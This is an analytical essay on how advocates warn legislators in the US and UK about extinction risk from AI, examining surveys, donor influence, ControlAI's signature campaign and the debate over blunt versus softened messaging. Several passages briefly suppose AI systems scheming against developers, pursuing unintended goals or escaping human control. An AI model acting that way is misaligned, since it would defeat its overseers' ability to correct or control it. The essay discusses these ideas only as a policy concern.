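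Yet when the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers directly, roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%, according to Field. The two results are compatible, because people tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and this one was about their greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 15% chance of catastrophe in thirty years, and is certain that fake videos are spreading now, may well write "fake videos". Similarly, only 1.3% mentioned environmental harm, but that doesn't mean the other 98.7% think AI causes none.

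The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the four could reach 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use, though the true figure is probably lower because some answers fell under several headings. Direct questions have the opposite fault, because they make everyone give an opinion on a risk that some have never thought about. The Rethink Priorities polls of the public also showed that a different answer format can change the result dramatically. A sceptic who tells a legislator that 3% of researchers worry about extinction is therefore misleading her, as is an advocate who says that 40% expect a catastrophe.

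### Hype

Some people question what the experts gain from the warning rather than what they know. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that a warning can work as hype even when the speaker is sincere. Companies tell investors that human-level AI is close, and a warning that AI could overpower humanity helps sell the product because it implies much the same thing about how powerful the technology will be. The institute argues that such warnings also encourage governments to race with China and distract them from the flaws of existing systems. Congressman Ritchie Torres responded to the prospect of superintelligence by calling for a new Manhattan Project, which fits this account rather well.

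The institute also cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. AI has changed a good deal since then, and doubts about a forecast don't prove that a warning is marketing.

The usual reply is that some of the people giving the warning have lost money by it. Hinton left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it. He says he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. After he refused, OpenAI said it would not take vested shares from former employees. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September 2026. It is hard to explain these decisions as advertising for companies the speakers had just left.

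Some resignations are stronger evidence of sincerity than others. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so he gave up less by resigning than a researcher early in their career would have. Resignations are also evidence only against the claim that people who warn of extinction are insincere. If AI Now is right that sincere warnings attract investment too, Coxon's could attract it as easily as Sam Altman's.

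Insiders may have influenced legislation less obviously by building support for whistleblower protections, which legislators could favor even if they rejected the scientists' case for testing. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 but supported its protections for whistleblowers, "especially given recent reporting". They cited a *Washington Post* article in which whistleblowers said OpenAI had illegally barred staff from airing safety risks. SB 53 also included whistleblower protections.

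### Regulatory capture

Some people also suspect that companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that hurt their competitors. Companies could benefit from such rules without writing them. Supporters of SB 1047 said that only a few major firms would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo saw that as a danger because those firms could influence the regulator to protect their power. A large company can also afford compliance more easily than a small one. And if the rules discouraged the release of open-source models, customers would have fewer free alternatives to the large company's products.

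Two facts about California's SB 1047 don't fit the idea that AI companies' warnings were a scheme to obtain regulation. The bill gave the companies a chance to get it, but OpenAI was opposed, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The bill also exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, which would have spared most start-ups.

But the fight over SB 1047 doesn't make the industry look sincere either. KQED reported that prominent industry figures, including many who had raised safety concerns, were calling those concerns science fiction as they fought the bill. When people warn of a danger while the warning has no consequences for them, then play it down when the state proposes to act, there is reason to doubt they meant it. So the fight weakens the capture objection but strengthens the suspicion that some executives' warnings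 were hype.

Companies could still want weak rules. In September 2026 OpenAI was pressing Congress for safety legislation, and later that month executives met Trump to endorse industry self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A mild national law might suit them if it overrode stricter state laws. The danger could be real even if companies benefit from the rules, just as untested drugs kill people even though drug approval favours large pharmaceutical companies that can afford clinical trials.

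### Donors

The remaining objection concerns advocates who don't work for AI companies. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described a network of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Their work in Washington depended largely on Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance. Open Philanthropy had put hundreds of millions of dollars into think tanks and into programmes that place staff in government. It funded AI or biosecurity staffers in all three Senate offices helping Schumer investigate AI. The RAND Corporation, which played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

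On this account, a legislator who thinks she is hearing a consensus may be hearing one donor's opinion several times. One researcher told Politico that Washington had "skipped entirely over" the question of whether the risk existed. Several critics asked for anonymity because they were afraid of losing funding, so donors may also have reduced the number of experts willing to disagree in public. The donors' influence might help explain how "doomsday scenarios" got onto the Senate's agenda in 2023, though who pays a staffer's salary is weak evidence of what his senator thinks.

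Independent scientists aren't entirely outside the network. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which started with a $5.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy and later received another $11 million. He had been an AI researcher for decades by then and his reputation didn't depend on the money, but a suspicious staffer could fairly ask about it. A researcher who quits an AI company may likewise take a job at a nonprofit with the same donors.

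Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that critics had also called its work on pandemics speculative, until Covid arrived. He argued that data on catastrophes are scarce because they haven't happened yet, and that a broad set of experts now recognised the risk from AI. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" and said people should weigh the arguments. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, pointed out that these donors had started building their network nearly ten years earlier, when hardly anyone else was interested. That makes it less likely that they were following a fashion, but it doesn't address the complaint that their money crowds out other opinions.

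Congressman Ted Lieu signed the CAIS statement in May 2023. That November, a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute cornered him at a film screening on Capitol Hill and urged him to restrict open-source AI. Lieu was noncommittal, and a few minutes later he told Politico he wasn't sure AI posed the kind of threat these groups described. "I believe that they believe what they're saying," he said, but he wondered why so few of them ever asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

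## What advocates report from private meetings with lawmakers

Ted Lieu told a reporter his doubts about the campaigner who had cornered him a few minutes earlier, but for most private meetings, only the advocate's account is available. The two most detailed accounts come from Akash Wasil, who visited congressional offices in 2023, and Leticia García Martínez, who has briefed British parliamentarians since 2024. Wasil expected scepticism, and García Martínez sometimes doubted that anyone would sign her statement, but both got a warmer reception than they had feared.

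### Wasil in Washington

In the spring of 2023, Wasil was working at CAIS on a response to a federal request for comments about AI accountability. He wanted to know what policymakers would think of a licensing system for advanced AI, and he asked 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance whether he should go and ask them. According to Orpheus and hath, the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and the few who had spoken to one hadn't discussed AI risk. One fairly prominent person told him not to go. Wasil later recalled that, before GPT-4, people commonly believed that "you will look weird/crazy if you talk to policymakers about AI extinction risk". He couldn't say how true this had been.

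He sent a short email to staffers who handled technology policy, saying he was at CAIS and describing his work. He doubts that any other subject would have got him 50 to 70 meetings in two months. He mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Staffers introduced him to two members of Congress.

Many of their questions were basic, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Most staffers had no firm opinion about AI risk. Some told him they were "actually quite worried about SkyNet-like AIs", referring to the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. That is between 6% and 8% of his meetings.

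These meetings are an imperfect test of how people respond to the extinction warning, because Wasil didn't lead with it. He told staffers that he worked on "global security risks from advanced AI", and loss of control was one of several dangers he listed. Some of the people who took him seriously may have been thinking about hackers rather than extinction.

CAIS released its statement on 30 May, about halfway through his trip, and he mentioned it to staffers from then on. He reports no comparison between the earlier and later meetings. Scoring each meeting would have let him estimate roughly how much the signatories' names influenced staffers. But the result would have been hard to interpret, because he also started bringing a printed summary about halfway through and was presumably getting better with practice.

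### ControlAI in Westminster

García Martínez and her colleagues started with no contacts in Parliament. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". Several said that lobbying on AI usually came from technology firms promoting its benefits.

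García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She asked the people she briefed to sign a public statement. When ControlAI first showed the text to some staffers and MPs, they predicted, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." One in three of the lawmakers she met signed it, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by that February.

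People who knew Parliament well had overestimated how risky the word "extinction" was. But the statement is fairly easy to sign. Its first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. That is true whether or not they are right, so an MP could sign it while privately thinking that extinction is very unlikely. The signatories themselves say only that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it has promised. An MP whose colleagues tease her about signing can point to the scientists, much as Rishi Sunak did in his speech.

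Signatories can also have other reasons for supporting the campaign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, said AI companies were racing towards a technology that they admit could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI, and said success would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". Someone who wanted only to prevent extinction might not ask for more AI development at home.

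### Establishing authority in the room

García Martínez hands over the list of CAIS signatories, briefly explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she lets the parliamentarian read. Some parliamentarians are surprised or uncomfortable that the people building the technology have signed. She tells them she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern.

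She explains the danger only after this because, by then, she says, the parliamentarian knows that other people care about the subject too. She starts with how developers make AI systems. They train a neural network on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so nobody fully understands the result.

The reaction she describes is mostly to AI company insiders. A parliamentarian startled that Sam Altman signed is responding to his job, since he is not known for research. If people pay attention because AI's builders are worried, a list of equally distinguished professors with no ties to AI companies might work less well.

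She also cites politicians. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said at the 2025 Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A Labour MP would find it awkward to call the idea crazy after a Labour minister said that.

García Martínez trained as an economist and has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy, so collecting signatures doesn't require a technical credential. She advises advocates to earn trust by admitting when a question falls outside their expertise, being open about how certain they are, and knowing the details where the listener expects it. She thinks that in Parliament "confidence is cheap and often suspect". Some technical researchers have told her that their training makes them ill-suited to this work, but she disagrees because several of her colleagues with scientific backgrounds do it very well. She doesn't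 say whether they collect more signatures than she does, though ControlAI could presumably check its records.

She also doesn't report ever having tried the briefing without the list. She predicts what would happen if she simply asserted that AI could cause extinction. Her prediction is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many of her signatories were persuaded by the famous names.

Some parliamentarians are impressed by the executives' names at first, but then suspect the executives of hyping AI to attract investment. García Martínez concedes that this is a fair concern, then replies that Bengio and Hinton are giving the same warning, and that some current and former employees of AI companies were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak out. She doesn't say how often this reply satisfies anyone.

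### What sceptics say

The sceptical replies García Martínez reports are rarely jokes about the people giving the warning. The staffer who thought ChatGPT was only good for recipes was mocking the product. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would step in if its AI posed unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for!" She suggests asking such people whether boards always prevent harm.

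Others accept the danger but think trying to control it is hopeless. They say governments can't even get videos of suicides off the internet, so they couldn't manage something this powerful. She answers that this is a reason to act before companies release the technology. Some people assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. In comments on García Martínez's first account, she adds that people get confused about loss of control because they think an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does.

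Technical credentials, even a Nobel Prize, don't help answer most of these objections. A computer scientist has no special insight into company boards, and someone who thinks nothing can be done already believes the warning. An economist can correct the mistake about programming by explaining how training works.

However, we know only the objections she chose to report. About 47 of the first 70 parliamentarians didn't sign, and she doesn't say how many found the warning absurd, how many disliked the proposed regulation, and how many never got around to signing.

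### Arriving with a bill

Staffers kept asking Wasil for draft legislation. He regretted going to Washington without any, and thought they would have taken him more seriously if he had brought some. He later helped draft legislation for the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group a friend was starting, and introduced the friend to some of the sympathetic staffers he had met.

The center's record tests his advice over a longer period. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 406 congressional meetings in less than two years. In April 2024 the center published a model bill, which it revised a year later to rely more on private auditors. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to pay for outside audits, and a small government office could block a release if it wasn't satisfied with the audit. The offices of three fairly senior members accepted the center's edits to their bills, and several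 other offices invited it to propose safety measures for defence and spending legislation.

That is much more than polite listening, but none of the bills the center had edited passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress. He wrote his account to appeal for money, because the center's usual donors had turned it down and it had 30 days left.

According to Green-Lowe, one of the most common questions in meetings was "What does group X think about your policy?" Most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing, so they need to know who is for and against them. Hall and Deardorff would expect this kind of political information to be useful to a busy office, but an AI professor wouldn't necessarily have it.

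British politicians also want to know what they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She has since tried to bring up practical steps earlier. According to its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI hired parliamentary lawyers to help write a full bill, presented it to the prime minister's office and advertised for a politician to introduce it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has since introduced the group's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. He did so as an individual member without the government's backing, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

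### One in three, one in two or one in thirteen

ControlAI's success rate depends on what one counts. García Martínez put it at one in three in May 2025, and Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, put it at about one in two. An outside assessment by lgonza and a co-author gives 48.5%, which is the share of politicians who signed after a meeting, among those who weren't already supporters. That figure excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting began.

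This stricter definition can't be why the rate went up, because leaving out politicians who had already decided to sign should have lowered it. Suppose ten politicians come to meetings, two have already decided to sign, and three of the other eight decide to sign afterwards. Counting everyone, the rate is five in ten, or 50%. Without the two early supporters, it is three in eight, or 38%.

About 23 of the first 70 parliamentarians García Martínez met signed, or one third. If 48.5% of all 126 had signed by the end, that would be about 61, so about 38 signatures would have to come from the 56 she met later. That is a rate of about 68%, twice the earlier one. Part of the increase may be only apparent, since some people she briefed early on may have taken months to sign.

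García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get because no other politician had taken the risk. Once there were 40 or 50, she says, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. The CAIS list was in her folder from the start, so it can't explain why she became more successful, though it may have been essential throughout. The improvement seems to have come from having other politicians' names, perhaps helped by her own practice and by public anger about deepfakes.

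By 5 May 2026, lgonza and the co-author had counted 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings. Dividing signatories by meetings gives 78%, but that includes signatories who never had a briefing. If each of 160 meetings had been with one politician who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% success rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 would have come some other way, and the two assessors attribute only 5 to 10 of them to emails from constituents.

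They also say that the campaign had reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which seems too high. That figure implies a total of about 1,400, but there were at least 1,629 eligible politicians: 650 in the House of Commons, more than 700 in the House of Lords, and 279 in the three devolved legislatures at the time. The share is therefore under 8%. Perhaps the assessors counted devolved signatories but divided by the number of Westminster members alone.

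| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers García Martínez met who signed, to May 2025 | Published figure | 1 in 3 |
| People not yet supporters who signed after a meeting, to May 2026 | Published figure | 48.5% |
| Signatories per meeting, to May 2026 | 125 ÷ 160 | 78% |
| Signatories per eligible UK politician, to May 2026 | 125 ÷ at least 1,629 | Under 8% |

We can't tell from these rates how many British politicians would sign if ControlAI briefed them all. The share would be 8% if everyone who hasn't signed would refuse, and about half if the politicians who have never been briefed are just like those who have. It is probably somewhere in between, because a politician who thinks the subject is nonsense is less likely to agree to a 45-minute briefing.

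ControlAI's campaign has gained signatories more slowly over time, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that its message was spreading "faster and faster", citing speeches, newspaper articles and debates. The campaign passed 100 signatories around December 2025, after about a year, or roughly eight a month. It added about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. In late July Ahmed still gave the total as more than 125. The people easiest to persuade may already have signed, or the staff may have been spending their time on amendments and bills.

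### How independent is the outside assessment?

The assessment comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. The assessors disclose all this and invite criticism. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, so a cautious reader would check their comparisons.

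In a comparison with eight other British campaigns, ControlAI was among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians, at about 94 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in its first year with the help of political insiders and Boris Johnson. Zero Hour, a small group promoting a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year.

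ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. The assessors say that 93 of the 125 signatories sat in Westminster, almost equally split between the two houses, so about 47 were MPs. That is about 35 MPs a year, well behind the People's Pledge but level with Zero Hour, which recruited 192 MPs in about five and a half years.

ControlAI's record is still impressive. Only about three of its employees were briefing UK politicians, and superintelligence was a much stranger subject in 2024 than climate change or the European Union. The record shows that a small group with an unfamiliar warning can recruit MPs about as fast as a small group with a familiar one, which would be surprising if most MPs thought the warning was crazy.

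The assessors also caution that some of these politicians might have spoken out without ControlAI, and that a large gap remains between signing a statement and changing the law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign asked MPs to do something much easier, sign a parliamentary motion, but it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's nearest equivalent in May 2026 was an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties had co-sponsored it, and the Commons hadn't yet considered it.

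### The United States, Canada and Germany

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. The combined total for Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 in the first months of 2026. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and a co-author. Andrea credits the group's work with prompting a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, though several of the witnesses Andrea lists were advocates, including Andrea, Malo Bourgon and Max Tegmark.

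In Britain, nine in ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings were with a parliamentarian in person. In the United States, by contrast, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress, plus staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months. The claim on its website to have briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff therefore refers mostly to staff, who still have to persuade the member they work for even if they believe the warning.

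ControlAI gives no success rate for any of these three countries, so the totals show only that offices will hear the warning. Felix De Simone, who lobbies for PauseAI US, had a similar experience at 16 congressional offices. Many had never heard of losing control of AI until he brought it up. He says they were more receptive than one might expect, and a few were even open to a pause.

### Courtesy and missing failures

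Some readers were less impressed by Wasil's reception than he was. One commenter on his account, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington starting in 2018, warned that "many staffers are hired for skill at pretending that they're listening", and that the least powerful half of Congress is the easiest to meet. Wasil hadn't mentioned committee chairs, who can stop a bill before the full House or Senate discusses it, but he agreed that they matter a great deal.

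ControlAI's access has similar limits. The assessors found records of at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry in little more than a year, and about one with ControlAI. They note that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the industry concentrates on ministers while ControlAI mainly briefs politicians outside the government. Still, the figures suggest that few of ControlAI's 125 supporters decide the government's AI policy.

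Green-Lowe concedes that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because humouring them is easier than offending them. He cites repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, and offices that contacted him for advice, as evidence that his own group was not just being humoured. García Martínez pays more attention to introductions, offers to host events and public support than to compliments. These are the right signs to look at, since each takes some of the politician's time or puts some of their reputation at risk.

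Accounts of meetings that went badly are much harder to find. The commenter from 2018 admits to having done poorly in Washington, but blames a lack of social skills and doesn't mention credentials. None of these advocates describes a politician laughing at the warning and showing them out. Such meetings may be rare, or advocates may not write them up. Several of the accounts are also appeals for money. Andrea invites donors to get in touch, and Wasil recommended giving to the Center for AI Policy, while disclosing that its founder was a friend. An advocate whose warnings were repeatedly laughed at would have little reason to say so publicly.

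Opponents of the warning also meet with lawmakers. In 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, chair of the House AI task force, told Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced AI was really that dangerous. If most legislators know as little about AI as Wasil and García Martínez found, they may be nearly as open to these opponents as to the advocates who warn them about AI risk.

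## Whether to state the extinction risk plainly or soften it

ControlAI took its warning to Parliament against expert advice. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign, recalls in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that many experts said extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window to raise with politicians. Some mentioned "downside risks" and told him to keep to "current issues". In 2023, a prominent figure in AI governance told Akash Wasil not to approach congressional staffers at all.

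Advocates had some reason to fear for their standing. Until recently, most academics dismissed research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Another researcher, Naomi Saphra, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

People who already had contacts in Washington also worried that newcomers would weaken their work. Orpheus and hath mention fears about "socially-inept and politically-incompetent newcomers", and Wasil thought these fears were reasonable. A staffer who found one visitor absurd might refuse to meet the next, even one from a different group.

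Polarisation was also a concern because a bill needed support from both parties in 2023, when Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House. Wasil found Congress unusually open-minded, but he thought this might not last if AI risk became a partisan issue.

### Ways to soften a warning

Some advocates talk about a different danger from the one that worries them. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, describes encouraging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest remark anyone made was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

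Other advocates understate the probability, saying that a catastrophe deserves attention even if it is very unlikely, while privately thinking it quite likely. A commenter on Soares's post warned that this can backfire, because people often hear that a tiny chance of something terrible deserves their attention and have learned to ignore such claims. Advocates can also soften their position by asking for a weaker law than they think is necessary.

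Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can say so without softening their view. Another commenter rejected Soares's view that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but agreed that people who raise their concerns should do so without embarrassment. Stated plainly, that commenter's view was that the risk is real and society should do more about it.

### Soares on courage

Nate Soares argues that when a speaker is ashamed of a belief, listeners notice and treat it as shameful. He urges advocates to have courage, by which he means naming what they think is the real problem. An advocate can do this politely, for example by telling a senator that he needn't agree and offering to work with him on other things. Soares's post also asked readers to preorder *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

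Soares also wants advocates to cite other people's credentials more often. They can ask a dismissive listener what he knows that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. A well-briefed sceptic could answer by naming Yann LeCun. Soares thinks people in Washington mistake LeCun's view for the scientific consensus, and that disagreement among scientists is a bad sign with a technology like this. Chuck Schumer reasoned similarly in 2023, but Zoe Lofgren wanted stronger evidence before California imposed rules.

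Most of the evidence in Soares's post is praise for the book. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People with slight personal connections to the book's authors, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly endorsed it too. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it publicly.

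The endorsements show that respected people will put their names to a very blunt book. They are weaker evidence about legislators, who have stayed publicly silent, as a defender of restraint would have expected. The dinner is also limited evidence. It shows that the other guests had misjudged the official, which is a good reason to doubt such judgments, but the official was already worried, so plain speech had not changed the official's mind.

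Soares and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its failure. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to ask for stronger regulation. The friend thought events had proved Soares wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought the bill had failed to get the message across. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the country behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. In his view, they saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He thinks it even looked "fishy", since people who believed everyone was going to die would be unlikely to ask for annual safety reports.

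Neither politician mentions SB 1047 in the remarks Soares quotes, and the bill also required testing and a means of shutdown. Soares concedes that the episode doesn't support his view over his friend's. Cruz's somewhat dismissive question to Elon Musk about killer robots annihilating humanity was also open to both readings. Some of Soares's friends thought it was a bad sign, but he thought it was a good one because Cruz was at least thinking about the danger. The friend who worked on SB 1047 was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but cautioned that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

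### Alfour's "Spectre"

Alfour thinks most organisations working on AI policy have misunderstood what is holding them back. He divides their task into getting politicians' attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because politicians don't want to die and most of them just haven't heard that superintelligence might kill them. He says organisations worry about respectability because they assume that persuasion is difficult.

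He uses "Spectre" for a pattern in which people who fear extinction keep finding respectable alternatives to telling politicians about it, such as testing AI models or joining think tanks that almost never mention extinction. He says this feels like professionalism to them.

ControlAI began with short campaigns on the 2023 AI safety summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes. It then raised money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence and extinction. Alfour says this campaign started with what he calls traditional methods, that the results were unclear, and that the group's effect was hard to judge. The group then switched to direct briefings, and by February 2026 it had 112 supporters in Britain's legislatures. This is the closest either man's post comes to a before-and-after comparison. But the campaign was already about extinction before the switch, so the new method may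 explain more of that support than the blunt message does.

The deepfake campaign also shows how campaigning on a substitute issue can damage trust. In the comments on Alfour's post, Oliver Habryka called the campaign misleading and guessed that ControlAI had really wanted to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it was misleading and defended its arguments about fraud and sexual abuse. If people who share ControlAI's fear of extinction can suspect it of hiding its motives, a legislator could too.

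Another commenter, unimpressed by the signatures, counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 and pointed out that 33 had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, especially to children. He looked up what five of the 35 had said about AI and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a group that tests AI models. Alfour considers this kind of work a distraction.

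Alfour replied that he was making a simpler point, that experts were wrong to say politicians could not hear about extinction. His evidence supports that well, but not his larger claim that the alternatives "don't work". For that, he would need to compare ControlAI's results with, for example, those of people lobbying for better testing of AI models. He also suggests that readers whose first instinct is to object that a signature isn't regulation should ask themselves why, but their motives don't affect whether the objection is correct.

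### The case for restraint

People who favor softer warnings can accept that a hundred British politicians will sign a blunt statement and still think bluntness would lose votes on a bill. Buck, a commenter on Soares's post who knows people who worked on SB 1047, argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack because fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He couldn't think of anyone who would have switched to supporting it, certainly not the companies and investors lobbying against it.

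Soares partly agrees. He recalls telling the authors that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he admits hindsight may have affected his memory. He and Buck disagree more about whether a mild law is worth having. Buck thinks SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of AI taking over. Soares thinks it implied that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously, and he suspects it helped turn Cruz and Vance, as well as Democrats such as Gavin Newsom and Nancy Pelosi, against regulation. Each side can blame the other's approach for polarising politicians.

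Advocates may also need to start with a narrower claim for some audiences. Buck thinks they should state their concerns plainly when asked, but signal which parts the listener may find hard to accept. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our stuff. If advocates treat both claims as obvious, a staffer may wonder whether they are ideologues or think the staffer is an idiot.

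Other organisations need politicians to keep consulting them. Wasil thought that some people in Washington would lose influence, or "seriousness points", if they were fully direct. For example, a think tank that advises a committee on computer chips might be able to add a useful safety requirement to a bill next year, but only if the committee still calls. A campaign group with no such relationship has less to lose by being blunt.

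A bad first impression could also spread. Leticia García Martínez found that British politicians were more willing to sign once colleagues they trusted had done so. If an early supporter had been ridiculed instead, others might have stayed away for years. Later briefings could not easily have undone that, so a cautious advocate might reasonably choose the approach whose worst outcome is less bad.

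Soares sees a similar danger in holding back. If an adviser spends a year talking to a legislator only about terrorists and bioweapons, then says that everyone is on track to die, the legislator may be exasperated and could fairly ask why the adviser hadn't mentioned it before.

Another commenter on Soares's post, who puts the risk at about 25%, objects to building support for a halt before agreeing on how to carry one out. He thinks a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, and compares it to leftists in Iran who said that the Shah's regime had to end and had little control over what replaced it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that an attack like the one on Sam Altman's home may have been foreseeable, because people sounded the alarm before they had built a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action. It implies that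 the remedy is a wider coalition, which doesn't require anyone to hide the risk of extinction.

These costs are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly the judgement of experienced people, and some of that judgement was wrong about Westminster. However, failures caused by bluntness may go unreported, as other bad meetings do.

### Wasil's second thoughts

Wasil rarely made loss of control his main point in 2023, and he later said he would probably emphasise it more. This was his considered opinion, as he had never tried the blunter message on a comparable set of staffers.

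He went further in a later review of the published conversation. By then, he wrote, policymakers already accepted that AI mattered for national security, and advocates should explain specific dangers, especially misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. He said Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by making sure America develops it first. He thought this wouldn't work for AI, mainly because of misalignment, since developing a system first doesn't help if nobody can control it.

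A staffer who hears only that AI is powerful and that China wants it could sensibly conclude that America should build it faster. This is a strong argument for mentioning loss of control too.

Wasil still believes in adapting the message to the audience. He advises people addressing the US government to explain how a proposal serves American interests, because officials will judge it on that basis. He says many advocates instead talk about what is best for humanity. An advocate can state plainly what might happen and still choose which reasons for concern to mention.

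### Telling the two views apart

A successful blunt briefing doesn't show that a softer one would have failed. Suppose 30 of 100 politicians sign after hearing about extinction. If 15 of the 100 would have signed after hearing only about cyberattacks, bluntness doubled the support. If 45 would have, bluntness reduced it by a third. ControlAI can count the 30, but it can't observe how many of the same politicians would have signed after a softer briefing.

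The blunt and mild warnings also have to come with the same request. A mild warning usually comes with a mild request, which more people will agree to, so comparing raw signature counts would make restraint look more effective even if bluntness were more persuasive.

The two views do make different predictions:

| Question | If Soares and Alfour are right | If defenders of restraint are right | What to observe |
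|---|---|---|---|
| Do offices stay in touch after a blunt first meeting? | About as often as after a soft one | Less often, especially if they are sceptical or powerful | Second meetings and requests for advice |
| Do people who join over a narrower harm come to care about extinction? | Rarely | Often | Their later statements and votes |
| Why are politicians more receptive now? | Partly because blunt advocates prepared the ground | Mostly because AI has improved | Legislatures with and without earlier briefings, in the same month |
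| What happens to a bill that names extinction? | Opponents have to address the danger | Opponents find it easier to ridicule | Debates and votes on similar bills |

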